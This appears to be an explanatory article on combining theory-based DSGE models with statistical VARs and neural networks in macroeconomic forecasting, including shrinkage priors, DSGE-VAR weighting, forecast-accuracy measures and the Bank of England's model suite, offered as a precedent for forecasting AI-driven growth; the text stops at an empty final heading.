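# Hybrid structural and statistical models in macroeconomic forecasting as a precedent for forecasting AI-driven growth

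## What do structural and statistical forecasting models each assume?

Macroeconomic forecasters predict economy-wide quantities such as output, inflation and unemployment, using two broad kinds of model. A structural model derives its forecasts from stated economic behaviour and constraints, such as the way firms set prices. A statistical model, or time-series model, forecasts from regularities in past data without specifying what causes them. Over several decades, econometricians have also built hybrid models that combine the two approaches, and central banks have learned to consult many models together. Their experience may be a useful precedent for forecasting AI-driven growth, the part of economic growth that artificial intelligence causes through production, research or investment. Some forecasters of AI-driven growth also extend past trends, while others reason from mechanisms. How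 useful the precedent is depends partly on what each kind of model assumes.

US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the quarter before (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). One way to forecast the next quarter is to assume growth will do what it has usually done after a fast quarter, which is fall back towards its average. The other is to ask why the quarter was fast and whether the reason will last. In March 2026 the New York Fed (2026), a regional arm of the US central bank, published a forecast of this second kind from its structural model, though not as an official forecast of the bank. It attributed the stronger outlook for 2026 mainly to investment, and higher inflation to rising costs, possibly from tariffs.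 A forecaster with such an explanation knows to lower the growth forecast if investment stalls. Someone extending the past pattern has no such cause to watch, but also can't go wrong by picking the wrong one.

Structural and statistical forecasts can differ much more about growth under AI than about next quarter's GDP, where they usually disagree by a percentage point or so and the actual figure is published within months. A statistical forecaster can extend the long and fairly steady record of output per person, which already includes the effects of electrification and the computer, and reach a modest figure for 2040 without mentioning AI. A structural forecaster might ask which tasks AI can do and how much extra output or research follows. That reasoning can lead to growth far outside the historical range, or to very little change if the tasks left to people limit overall output.

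### Autoregressions and VARs

An autoregression predicts a variable from its own past values. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that past data give

$$g_t = 1.4 + 0.3\,g_{t-1} + e_t,$$

where $g_t$ is GDP growth in quarter $t$ and $e_t$ is whatever the equation fails to predict. After a quarter of 4.3% growth the forecast is 2.7%, then 2.2%, and it soon settles at 2%.

A vector autoregression (VAR) does the same job for several variables together, predicting each from its own past values and those of the others. Adding the interest rate $r_t$ to the example gives two equations:

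$$g_t = 2.2 + 0.3\,g_{t-1} - 0.2\,r_{t-1} + u_t$$
$$r_t = 0.2 + 0.1\,g_{t-1} + 0.9\,r_{t-1} + v_t$$

If the interest rate is 4%, the growth forecast is again 2.7%, but it drops to 2.3% if the rate is 6%. To forecast two quarters ahead, the forecaster feeds the first quarter's forecasts for both variables back into the equations, then repeats this step for each further quarter.

A vector autoregression (VAR) doesn't explain why high interest rates precede slower growth. High rates may discourage borrowing, or the central bank may raise them when it expects a slowdown that would have happened anyway. In *Vector Autoregressions*, Stock and Watson (2001) judged VARs powerful tools for describing data and forecasting, but argued that separating causation from correlation requires economic theory or knowledge of institutions as well as statistics. A forecast doesn't need to separate the two as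 long as past correlations persist. A standard VAR assumes they will, because its coefficients stay fixed.

The practical problem is the number of coefficients. With $n$ variables and $p$ past quarters (lags) of each, every equation has $np$ coefficients and a constant, so the system has $n(np+1)$. The example above has six. With four lags it would have 18, and Stock and Watson's case of nine variables and four lags has 333. Sixty years of quarterly data provide only 240 observations of each variable. An equation with many free coefficients will always fit the past well, but part of what it fits is chance variation, which then distorts its forecasts. The shortage of data is worse than the number of observations suggests because, as Litterman (1986) pointed out in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, forecasters really need to observe business cycles, and there have been few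 of those.

### Shrinkage and the Minnesota prior

The older remedy was to leave variables out. Litterman objected that both choices are extreme. Including a variable with a free coefficient treats its effect as completely unknown, while leaving it out treats the effect as known to be exactly zero. Forecasters' knowledge is nearly always somewhere in between, and they can express it with a prior, a probability distribution over the coefficients that they set before using the data in hand.

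For a single coefficient the arithmetic is short. Let the data alone suggest a value $b$ with standard error $s$, and let the prior have mean $m$ and standard deviation $v$. The combined estimate is

$$w\,b + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{1/s^2}{1/s^2 + 1/v^2}.$$

If the data alone give an estimate of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.4, and the prior has mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, then $w$ is 0.2 and the combined estimate is 0.12. Statisticians call this pull toward the prior mean shrinkage. It is small when the data are informative. With a standard error of 0.05, for example, the estimate would fall only to 0.56.

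Litterman showed the effect in a simulation with six possible explanatory variables. When he had 13 observations and the variables explained about a quarter of the variation, the mean squared error of the estimated coefficients was 4.23 when he estimated all six freely, 0.90 when he kept only the most important one, and 0.62 with the prior. With 31 observations and almost no noise, free estimation and the prior did equally well. The set-up favoured the prior because he drew the true coefficients from it, but a prior whose variance was wrong by a factor of four still gave an error of 0.81 in the 13-observation case.

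Litterman's own prior, now called the Minnesota prior after his employer, the Minneapolis Fed, starts from the rough guess that each variable will keep its current value next quarter, apart from a constant drift. In every equation, the coefficient on the variable's own most recent value has a prior mean of one, and all the others have a prior mean of zero. The prior is tighter for older lags and for other variables. With Litterman's preferred settings, the standard deviation is 0.2 on a variable's own first lag, 0.05 on its own fourth lag, and 0.04 on the first lag of another variable of similar volatility. Evidence in the data can move any coefficient away from its prior mean, but it must be stronger where the prior is tighter, as it is for the effect of inventories from a year ago on unemployment.

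Litterman tried this on a seven-variable system with six lags, which has 43 coefficients in each equation. When his test period began in 1971, he had about ninety quarters of data to estimate them from. Over 1971–75, the unrestricted system's errors for output growth averaged 1.20 times those of a no-change forecast. With the prior, the ratio fell to 0.70 for output growth, from 1.62 to 0.76 for unemployment, and from 1.39 to 1.13 for investment, which was still worse than forecasting no change. He had chosen the prior's tightness by seeing what worked best in hindsight, so he ran a second test on 1976–79 against two commercial forecasting firms that used structural models and judgement. The VAR with the prior forecast inflation better than both firms, but one of them, Data Resources, forecast unemployment better.

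The effect of a no-change prior depends on the variable it applies to. A no-change prior on the level of output, with a free constant, pulls the forecast towards steady trend growth. A no-change prior on the growth rate pulls the forecast towards the latest growth rate, though Litterman thought a prior mean below one might suit output growth better. The choice has little effect on a two-quarter forecast but a large effect on a twenty-year one.

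Shrinkage has since made much larger VARs usable. Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, report that VARs with dozens or even hundreds of variables forecast well, and that priors have been essential to their success; newer methods also use the data to help set the amount of shrinkage. The Minnesota prior contains hardly any economics. Del Negro and Schorfheide (2003), in *Priors from General Equilibrium Models for VARs*, describe its justification as statistical, since forecasters already knew that no-change forecasts were fairly accurate. Del Negro and Schorfheide instead base the prior on an economic theory, which produces the hybrid known as a DSGE-VAR.

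### A small structural model

The structural model is a small dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, in which forward-looking households, firms and policymakers face random shocks. It reduces to three equations.

The spending equation describes households choosing between consuming now and later. They spend more now if they expect to be better off later, and less if the interest rate is high relative to expected inflation. The price-setting equation describes firms that lose output when they change prices out of line with normal inflation. To limit these losses, firms look ahead, so current inflation depends on the inflation they expect next and on how high demand is relative to their capacity to produce. The central bank follows an interest-rate rule, gradually raising its rate when inflation or output is above target and lowering it when either is below. Three kinds of shock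 affect the system: unexpected departures from this rule, changes in government spending, and changes in productivity growth.

Suppose the central bank raises its rate unexpectedly. Households postpone spending and output falls. Weaker demand lowers firms' costs, so inflation falls too. Following the rule, the central bank then lowers the rate in response to the lower inflation and output. Households and firms in the model expect this, which softens their initial response, so the modeller has to solve the three equations together.

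Such a model is more restricted than a VAR. This one has 13 parameters, including the size and persistence of the shocks, while a VAR in the same three variables with four lags has 39 coefficients, not counting the variances of its errors. The structural model needs fewer parameters because it relies on the assumptions that households and firms optimise, that they understand the economy they live in, and that the modeller has described their problem correctly. If those assumptions are badly wrong, the forecasts will be wrong as a result, and more data will not correct them.

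This model assumes that total factor productivity (TFP), the output that measured labour and capital do not account for, grows at a constant average rate plus random disturbances. That assumption is especially relevant to a comparison with AI because no one in the model does research or invents anything. The model explains fluctuations around the trend but not the trend itself, so its account of long-run growth is about as causal as an autoregression's.

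### The Lucas critique

Lucas made the best-known argument for modelling behaviour in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, published in 1976. People's decisions depend on what they expect, and their expectations depend on how the government and central bank behave. The coefficients of a relation estimated under one policy regime therefore reflect that regime, and the relation may fail under another, even if its forecasts were good before the change.

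Households, for example, base their spending on their long-run income, which they estimate from recent income. An equation estimated from past data, with consumption as a weighted average of past income, will therefore forecast well. But if the government announces a permanent supplement to everyone's income, households will make the full increase in spending at once, while the equation will predict a gradual rise as the supplement enters the average.

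Lucas quantified a second case, a tax credit for investment. Existing estimates assumed that any credit would be permanent, but a government fighting recessions wants a temporary one, which gives firms a reason to bring projects forward. For a credit that alternates between five years off and one year on, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times the standard estimate, though he expected more realistic delays in investment to reduce the figure.

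Lucas aimed his critique at comparisons of policies, and concluded that it is only occasionally significant for short-term forecasts. Forecasters of his day kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting them after recent errors, which works for a few quarters when coefficients drift slowly. He also allowed for drift unrelated to policy, and thought that a random walk probably describes well how technological change shifts production. That assumption is convenient for quarterly forecasts, but it treats the shifts as random and so doesn't model the effects of a particular technology.

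Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, accepted the logic but doubted that it described most policy work, in which officials project the effects of particular decisions under a rule the public already expects. He objected instead that the builders of structural models distinguished one equation from another by leaving out variables with little justification. For example, the weather in Brazil seems to have no place in an equation for American coffee demand, but consumers who read about a frost may stock up before the price rises. He called the resulting claims to have isolated cause and effect "incredible". He still considered the models useful for forecasting, because restrictions on a large system can reduce forecast errors even when they are false, as long as they are not wildly false. The same reasoning supports the Minnesota prior. It also means that a theory can improve a forecast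 without being true, so a good forecasting record is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

Post-war economists built systems of equations for variables such as consumption, investment and wages, and by the 1970s the largest had hundreds of equations. The economic turmoil of that decade damaged confidence in these models, Lucas attacked their use for policy, and Sims proposed VARs as a replacement in 1980. Over the next few years, Litterman and others made VARs practical for forecasting. Academic theorists meanwhile developed DSGE models, but central banks were slow to adopt them. In 2003 Del Negro and Schorfheide described them as still scarcely used in policymaking, partly because of their reputation for poor forecasts. Frank Smets and Raf Wouters changed that with models published in 2003 and 2007. Their models added capital, sticky wages, consumption habits and costs of adjusting investment,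 and the 2007 version fits seven US series: output, consumption, investment, wages, hours, inflation and the interest rate. By 2012, according to *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting* (Del Negro and Schorfheide, 2012), the Swedish central bank, the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Board all had their own DSGE models.

### Measuring forecast accuracy

A point forecast is a single number, such as 2.5% growth. A density forecast assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Martin and colleagues explain how a model with uncertain parameters produces a density forecast. For each plausible set of parameter values, the model implies a distribution of outcomes. The forecaster averages these distributions, giving more weight to parameter values that the data and the prior support. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, notes that a point forecast does not show lopsided risks,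 which matter to a central bank that is more concerned about inflation above its forecast than below it.

The usual yardstick for point forecasts is the root mean squared error (RMSE). Over $N$ forecasts $\hat{y}_i$ of outcomes $y_i$,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}.$$

Root mean squared error (RMSE) gives large errors more weight because it squares them. Three perfect forecasts and one two-point miss have an RMSE of 1, the same as four one-point misses. By this measure, Stock and Watson's three-variable VAR did at least as well as autoregressions for US inflation, unemployment and interest rates over 1985–2000, and both beat a forecast of no change. Stock and Watson re-estimated the models each quarter, so no forecast used later observations.

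The log score is a common measure for density forecasts. It is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. For example, two forecasters might both centre a bell curve on 2.5% growth, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the other of 1.5. Their RMSE is identical whatever happens. If growth comes in at 2.5%, the confident forecaster scores −0.2 and the cautious one −1.3. If it comes in at 4.3%, the scores are −6.7 and −2.0. One surprise of that size cancels the confident forecaster's gains from several good quarters, so the log score heavily penalises forecast distributions that are too narrow.

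Both measures compare a forecast with an outcome, but GDP figures are revised after they are first published. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that the government first put growth in that quarter at 3.4%. A forecast of 3.5% therefore looked almost perfect in October and nearly a point too low by the end of November. The revision also changed the starting point for the next forecast. The autoregression above gives 2.4% from the first figure and 2.7% from the revised one. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) presents the revised figure alongside an estimate of 2.9% for the quarter then under way. Forecasters need such estimates of the present, called nowcasts, because official figures arrive late.

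Coroneo finds that data revisions are a serious problem for GDP but much less of one for inflation. A model that uses revised figures has information that no forecaster had at the time, so a fair test uses real-time data, the figures available on the day of each forecast, and states which later release the forecasts are judged against. Litterman took this precaution in his test against the commercial firms.

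## How can a theory-based model guide a statistical one?

A DSGE-VAR shrinks a VAR's coefficients as the Minnesota prior does, but towards values implied by a DSGE model. The result is still a VAR, and its coefficients can depart from those values to fit the data, though the shrinkage keeps them closer than the data alone would.

Beth Ingram and Charles Whiteman developed the idea in the early 1990s, at first with David DeJong, and in 1994 proposed it as a replacement for the Minnesota prior. Their theory was a simple growth model without money or inflation. As Del Negro and Schorfheide recount, it helped a VAR forecast output, consumption, investment and hours worked. Ingram and Whiteman showed how accuracy varied with the weight on the theory, but only after the errors were known, and a forecaster has to choose the weight before then. Del Negro and Schorfheide used a theory that also covers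 inflation and interest rates, and added ways to choose the weight in advance and to learn about the theory's parameters from the data.

### Adding observations from a theory

Suppose a forecaster has 80 quarters of data, too few to estimate a VAR precisely. The forecaster could simulate another 48 quarters from the three-equation DSGE model described earlier, append them to the real data, and estimate the VAR on all 128. The simulated quarters would have little effect on coefficients that can be estimated precisely from the real data, and more effect on the others. The prior weight λ is the ratio of simulated to real observations, which is 0.6 here.

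A simulated sample would contain chance variation of its own, so the prior would change every time someone ran the program. Del Negro and Schorfheide avoid this by working with moments, the average values of products such as this quarter's inflation times last quarter's interest rate. Least squares, the standard way to estimate a VAR, uses the data only through such products, and the theory implies an exact average for each one. Their procedure has four steps:

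1. Choose values for the theory's parameters, such as the strength of the central bank's response to inflation. Together they are written as $\theta$.
2. Solve the model and compute the moments it implies.
3. Multiply these moments by $\lambda T$, where $T$ is the number of actual observations, as if they came from a sample of that size.
4. Add the corresponding sums from the actual data and estimate the VAR from the total.

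Let $Y$ hold the actual values of the variables, and let $X$ hold the lagged values that predict them, along with a constant. Let $\Gamma_{xx}(\theta)$ and $\Gamma_{xy}(\theta)$ be the theory's averages for the same products. For a given $\theta$, the posterior mean of the coefficients, the central estimate after combining prior and data, is

$$\tilde\Phi(\theta) = \left(\lambda T\,\Gamma_{xx}(\theta) + X'X\right)^{-1}\left(\lambda T\,\Gamma_{xy}(\theta) + X'Y\right).$$

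If λ is zero, the theory has no effect and the formula gives the plain VAR. As λ goes to infinity, the coefficients approach the ones the theory implies.

The arithmetic is easier to see with one variable and one lag. Say the theory implies that 0.2 of any departure from average survives into the next quarter, while least squares on the actual data gives 0.6. Assume also that the variable has the same second moment (average squared value) in the theory as in the data. With λ at 0.6, the theory's share of the observations is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375, and the estimate is

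$$0.375 \times 0.2 + 0.625 \times 0.6 = 0.45.$$

At λ = 2 the theory's share would be two-thirds and the estimate would be 0.33. This weighting is the shrinkage formula from the previous section with a particular prior. If $s$ is the standard error of the estimate from the data, adding λT artificial observations is equivalent to using a prior with standard deviation $s/\sqrt{\lambda}$, or about $1.3s$ when λ is 0.6.

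Litterman's Minnesota prior treats each coefficient separately and contains no information about how variables move together. Artificial observations from a DSGE model add that information. The model links spending, inflation and the interest rate, so its moments restrict combinations of coefficients across all the equations. The resulting prior is tighter for combinations that can be estimated more precisely from data the model generates.

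Nobody knows the right $\theta$ either, so Del Negro and Schorfheide give it its own prior and update it with the data. Values of $\theta$ gain probability if the VAR they imply lies close to the actual data. For example, the prior for the central bank's long-run response to inflation had a mean of 1.5, meaning that the bank eventually raises its rate by 1.5 points for each point of excess inflation. Data for 1959–79 lowered the mean to 1.3 when λ was 1. Even when λ is infinite and the actual data can no longer move the VAR away from the theory, they still help determine which version of the theory it follows.

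The theory's three variables don't exactly follow a VAR with a finite number of lags, so a four-lag VAR only approximates the theory. More lags would reduce the discrepancy. λ also has a practical lower limit, because too few artificial observations don't produce a proper prior. The three-variable system with four lags needs at least 16 artificial observations, so with 80 actual quarters λ has to be at least 0.2.

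### Choosing the weight

Del Negro and Schorfheide compute the marginal data density for a grid of λ values and choose the λ that gives the highest value. The marginal data density is the probability density that the model assigns to the observed data, averaged over all the parameter values the prior allows. It is low under a very tight prior if the theory is wrong, because the prior then concentrates probability on data unlike those observed. It is also low under a very loose prior, which spreads probability over a wide range of coefficients, most of which fit poorly.

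The one-variable case has an exact solution, which Del Negro, Schorfheide and colleagues (2006) derive in *On the Fit of New-Keynesian Models*. It simplifies when the second moments are equal, as in the example above, and the random shocks have a variance of one. Let $t$ be the gap between the theory's coefficient and the data's, measured in standard errors. The log of the marginal data density is then

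$$\ln p(\lambda) = \text{constant} - \frac{t^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} - \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{1}{\lambda}\right).$$

The term with $t^2$ is the loss of fit from pulling the estimate towards the theory, and it grows with λ. The last term is a penalty for complexity. It vanishes when λ is infinite, because then there is no coefficient left to estimate, and it grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The best compromise is

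$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{t^2-1} \quad \text{if } t > 1,$$

and infinity otherwise. If the data's estimate is within one standard error of the theory's, the data give no reason to depart from the theory at all. A gap of about 1.6 standard errors gives the λ of 0.6 used above. At four standard errors λ falls to 0.07, and the estimate of 0.45 becomes 0.575.

If the optimal weight on the theory is finite, the data fit better once the theory's restrictions are relaxed, which suggests that the theory is wrong somewhere. If that weight is also well above the minimum, the theory still improves on what a short sample can establish by itself. But a finite optimum is weak evidence against the theory on its own. In the one-variable case, a correct theory would produce one about a third of the time, because the data's estimate falls more than one standard error from the theory's value that often by chance.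 Del Negro and colleagues therefore also compare the density at the optimum with the density at infinity. In the example, the ratio of the two is only 1.4 when the estimate is 1.6 standard errors from the theory's value, but about 450 when it is four away. A full VAR has many coefficients, so small discrepancies can add up to strong evidence.

Looking at the whole range of λ also corrects a bias in how economists commonly judged DSGE models, which was by their probability relative to a VAR with a very loose prior. That comparison tends to favour the DSGE model almost automatically, because the penalty for the VAR's complexity grows without limit as its prior loosens. Sims complained in 2003 that such probabilities jump between nearly zero and nearly one, depending on the data set and the VAR's prior. Del Negro, Schorfheide and colleagues (2004), in *On the Fit and Forecasting Performance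 of New-Keynesian Models*, presented the continuous weight λ partly as an answer to him.

### A forecasting test on US data

To test the method, Del Negro and Schorfheide forecast US output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the central bank steers. They made forecasts at 90 quarterly dates from 1975 to 1997, each time estimating a four-lag VAR on 80 quarters of data. Each equation therefore had about six observations per coefficient, a ratio similar to that of the larger VARs then used in actual forecasting.

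As λ, the weight on the theory, increased from zero, forecast accuracy across all three variables improved substantially, stayed fairly level between 0.5 and 5, and then fell sharply as λ approached infinity, where the theory fully constrains the VAR. Choosing λ by the marginal data density usually gave a value near 0.6, or 48 artificial observations, though the density was almost flat between 0.5 and 2. These values roughly matched the one that turned out best for forecasts a quarter ahead, so choosing λ in advance this way worked about as well as choosing it with hindsight.

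Longer forecasts did best with more weight on the theory, because errors in a VAR's coefficients compound each quarter. If the true coefficient in a one-variable model is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.7, the forecast of how much of a shock remains is about 17% too high after one quarter but more than three times the true value after eight. Adding artificial observations reduces this sampling error but increases the bias towards the theory. Beyond about two artificial observations per actual one, the bias generally became the bigger problem.

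With λ chosen in advance, the DSGE-VAR reduced the RMSE by the following percentages. Negative numbers mean it did worse. Output and inflation are cumulative over the forecast period.

| Quarters ahead | Output: gain over plain VAR | Output: gain over Minnesota prior | Inflation: gain over plain VAR | Inflation: gain over Minnesota prior | Interest rate: gain over plain VAR | Interest rate: gain over Minnesota prior |
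|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 7.3 | −7.6 |
| 4 | 15.1 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | −1.9 |
| 8 | 12.4 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 8.4 | −0.2 |
| 16 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 5.8 | 2.4 |

The gains over the plain VAR are sizeable everywhere, but the Minnesota prior is harder to beat. One quarter ahead, economic theory improved output and inflation forecasts by only 1 to 2% over Litterman's statistical rule of thumb, and it made interest-rate forecasts worse. The advantage for output and inflation was much larger at four years. At that horizon, however, the Minnesota prior forecast output slightly worse than no prior did, so part of the 21.6% gain reflects a weak benchmark. *Take your model bowling* (Del Negro and Schorfheide, 2003), a plain-language account of the method by its developers, describes its forecasts as comparable to those of a VAR with the Minnesota prior.

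There are other reasons to treat the long-horizon figures with caution. Twenty-two years contain only five or six separate four-year periods, and Del Negro and Schorfheide did not report tests of statistical significance. They also stressed that their results apply to one DSGE model and one VAR. The output series was in 1996 dollars, so it was a later revision of the figures forecasters saw in the 1970s and 1980s. The theory also reflected some hindsight, because its prior for the central bank's behaviour was centred on values that the economist John Taylor published in 1999, after the last forecast date.

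The theory also can't have produced the four-year gains for output by explaining economic growth, because it takes productivity growth as given. Its prior puts average growth at about 2% a year, with considerable uncertainty. The theory instead guides the VAR's estimates of how output, inflation and interest rates return to normal after a shock. A theory of how research or automation raises productivity could guide a VAR in the same way, but the 1975–97 results are not evidence of how well it would forecast.

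The DSGE-VAR also allows a causal interpretation, which a plain VAR lacks. The DSGE model specifies how each kind of shock first moves the three variables, and Del Negro and Schorfheide use that pattern to separate the VAR's errors into monetary, spending and productivity shocks. Every way of separating them fits the data equally well, so the causal interpretation depends on the theory even when λ is small. The data do influence how each shock's effects develop afterwards. For example, a monetary surprise has no permanent effect on output in the DSGE model, but the estimated DSGE-VAR was consistent with a wide range of long-run effects. Del Negro and Schorfheide also used the method to predict the effects of changing the central bank's policy rule.

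### A larger theory and mixed results

The Smets-Wouters model, with its seven variables, seemed much better than an easily criticized three-equation model. Smets and Wouters had found that it fitted euro-area data better than VARs with loose priors, while earlier and simpler DSGE models had done worse than even basic VARs. Del Negro and Schorfheide joined Smets and Wouters to check whether economists still needed to worry about errors in the theory. They used a VAR to measure those errors, whereas the 2004 work had used the theory to improve a VAR. Statistical tests had already rejected many DSGE models against less restrictive ones, as Del Negro and Schorfheide (2006) noted in *How Good Is What You've Got?*, but a rejection alone doesn't show how large the error is or where it lies.

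Del Negro and colleagues used a modified version of the model on US data. In the theory, output, consumption, investment and wages share one long-run trend, so the VAR included terms that tend to bring the four series back together when they drift apart. The marginal data density again formed an inverse U as λ varied. They made forecasts from 58 overlapping samples of 120 quarters each. One quarter ahead, the DSGE model and the VAR with a loose prior were about equally accurate overall, and the DSGE-VAR clearly beat both. In their 2004 draft, they also report that the gains from relaxing the theory were largest at medium horizons and that forecasts of inflation and real wages hardly improved.

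Relaxing the restrictions also showed which parts of the theory held up. The effects of monetary and technology shocks changed little, which is reassuring for a central bank that uses the model to study interest rates. The effects of several other shocks did change, particularly in the long run. Del Negro and colleagues also removed features from the theory one at a time. They found strong evidence against a version without consumption habits, but much weaker evidence against one in which firms and workers don't link prices and wages to past inflation. They concluded that the theory's errors were still too large to ignore, but no longer large enough to rule out everyday policy use.

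The *Journal of Business and Economic Statistics* published the final version in April 2007 as an invited address. Christiano, Gallant and colleagues (2007) responded in *Comment*, part of a discussion that also included Sims, Jon Faust and Lutz Kilian. The four original researchers replied in *The 2007 Invited Address* (Del Negro, Schorfheide and colleagues, 2007).

Kolasa, Rubaszek and Skrzypczyński got a contrary result in 2010. When they built the prior from the 2007 version of the Smets-Wouters model, the DSGE model forecast better alone than as part of a DSGE-VAR. In their 2012 review, Del Negro and Schorfheide offered two possible reasons. The 2007 model has several features designed to improve its forecasts, which leaves less for the VAR to correct. Kolasa and his co-authors also specified their VAR entirely in changes, which left out the terms that keep trending series from drifting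 apart. If Del Negro and Schorfheide are right, the value of the combination depends on how good the theory already is and on technical choices that have little to do with economics.

A single λ also forces the forecaster to place the same confidence in everything the theory implies. An economist may trust a theory's long-run predictions but not its predictions for the next two quarters. The method that Sims (2016) proposed in *Making Macro Models Behave Reasonably* lets the forecaster give more weight to the theory's long-run properties than to its short-run ones, and makes the theory's causal assumptions more explicit. Whether to give the long-run properties more weight depends on the theory. Some of the Smets-Wouters model's clearest conflicts with the data were in the long run, so a tighter long-run prior would have given more weight to one of its weaker parts.

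Other economists have combined DSGE models with a different statistical method, the dynamic factor model, which summarises many data series using a few common influences. In 2006 Jean Boivin and Marc Giannoni equated those influences with the driving variables of a DSGE model. In 2010 Schorfheide, Keith Sill and Maxym Kryshko used this approach to forecast series that their DSGE model did not contain.

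### Training a neural network on simulated economies

Machine learning has revived the idea of generating data from a theory. A neural network needs far more observations than macroeconomists have, and a DSGE model can generate any number of them. Chib, Tan and Zhang (2025), in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to forecast the seven Smets-Wouters variables. Each network had about 52,500 parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models but still a lot for 231 quarters of real training data.

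They first estimated a version of the Smets-Wouters model on data for 1947–59, allowing for extreme shocks and for periods of high and low volatility. They then used it to simulate 10,000 artificial histories of 1,000 quarters, each with a different plausible set of parameters. They sorted the values of each variable into ten bins with roughly equal numbers of observations, which made forecasting similar to predicting the next word. Each network takes the bins of all seven variables for the past four quarters and estimates the probability that one variable will fall into each of its bins next.

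The usual recipe in machine learning would be to train on the simulated data first and adjust the network on the real data afterwards. Chib and colleagues argue that 231 quarters would barely change a network that had already learned from ten million, so they mixed the two sources throughout. In each batch of training examples, 10% were real and 90% simulated. The network minimises

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{real}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{simulated}},$$

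where each $L$ is the average of minus the log probability that the network gave to the correct bin, and α is the real share. They interpret the mix as the strength of a prior. In the terms of the DSGE-VAR, nine parts theory to one part data correspond to a λ of 9, far above the 0.6 that suited a three-variable VAR. A network with so many parameters plausibly needs more support from theory. The theory itself doesn't learn during this process, though. In a DSGE-VAR the data keep revising the theory's parameters, while here they stay as estimated from the first 50 quarters. The theory has 50 parameters, so its priors must have had a large influence on the simulated histories.

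Chib and colleagues tested the networks on the 31 quarters from late 2017 to mid-2025, a period that includes the pandemic and the inflation that followed. They scored the networks and a conventional four-lag VAR by the average log probability each gave to the correct bin, a version of the log score. The networks did better for output, consumption, investment, inflation and the interest rate, and the VAR did better for wages and hours worked. The networks' clearest success was the interest rate, for which the network's most likely bin was correct in 22 quarters and the VAR's in 15.

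The results for output growth are much weaker. The network scored −2.28 and the VAR −3.40, but equal probabilities for all ten bins would have scored −2.30. The network therefore scored better than the VAR mainly because it avoided the VAR's confident mistakes, and its forecasts contained very little information about next quarter's growth. The VAR also scored worse than equal probabilities for consumption, investment and inflation, so it was a weak benchmark. A DSGE-VAR or a VAR with the Minnesota prior would have better tested whether the network adds anything to older ways of combining theory and data.

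Comparing two versions of the network is more informative about the theory. When Chib and colleagues raised the share of real data to 90%, the score for inflation fell from −2.01 to −2.21 and the score for the interest rate from −0.87 to −1.20. The score for output growth fell just below the equal-probability score. They attribute the decline to overfitting of the short historical sample. The score for hours worked improved from −0.70 to −0.56, perhaps because the DSGE model describes hours badly. The best weight on the theory may therefore differ across variables.

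Theory can also be part of the forecasting model itself. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) keeps a theory-based model of how the economy moves from one year to the next, but replaces the theory's assumptions about household behaviour with a network trained on household survey data to imitate how people spend and work. The model's one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8% of the actual levels of output, consumption and productive capital. This is a fairly easy test, because such levels normally change by only a few per cent a year, and the model did worse at abrupt turns such as the one in 2020.

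## How do central banks use many models to make one forecast?

A DSGE-VAR combines theory and data in one set of equations, but central banks mostly keep the two separate. They consult several different models, called a suite, when they make a forecast, and their staff reconcile the results. The Bank of England, which normally publishes a three-year forecast for the UK economy four times a year, has described its procedure in some detail.

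### One forecast at the Bank of England

When the Bank of England prepared its February 2026 forecast, official quarterly GDP figures ended in the third quarter of 2025. Staff therefore first had to estimate the fourth quarter of 2025, which was already over, and the first quarter of 2026, which was under way. According to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), they use purely statistical models for both. For inflation, they forecast each detailed component of the consumer price index separately from its past pattern, and they also use this method for the quarter after these two.

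For GDP and the labour market, Bank of England staff use SC-MIDAS, a model that combines business surveys with official monthly data. Surveys come out early but measure output only indirectly. Six months before the official quarterly GDP figure is due, the model puts nearly all its weight on surveys. By publication day, more than 80% of the weight is on monthly GDP, since three monthly figures largely determine the quarterly one. *The inaugural Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum* (Bank of England, 2025) reports that in tests on 2005–19, the typical error fell over those six months from about 0.45 percentage points to just over 0.1.

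For the next twelve quarters, up to early 2029, the main tool is COMPASS, a DSGE model of an economy open to foreign trade. It takes the statistical estimates for the first two quarters as given and forecasts from there. COMPASS covers only about twenty variables, so a second model derives missing series, such as unemployment, from COMPASS's results using accounting identities and simple statistical relations. A model of households, companies and banks estimates how interest rates and credit conditions affect each group. Other sets of models inform the forecasts for wages and for the economy's capacity to produce.

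Some inputs come from outside the Bank. Staff base the paths of energy prices, the exchange rate and Bank Rate (the Bank's policy interest rate) on market prices, and they assume that the government will do what it has announced on tax and spending. The result is a conditional forecast, which describes what would happen if those paths came true. The Bank's policymakers don't have to believe that they will. The February 2026 forecast put inflation at 2.0% in April, but actual inflation was 2.8%. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), one of those policymakers, attributed almost the whole gap to an unforeseen energy shock. A better model of British wages or spending would therefore have made little difference.

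Staff and policymakers then use judgement to adjust the models' output for reasons the models do not include. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) gives an example. Members of the Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set Bank Rate, had come to believe that high inflation was feeding into wages more strongly and for longer than the models implied, so they changed the forecasts for inflation and wages. The process takes five or six weeks of meetings and ends when a majority of the committee agrees that the forecast is a "reasonable baseline", a weaker endorsement than the "best collective judgement" it used to represent.

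### Why the work divides by horizon

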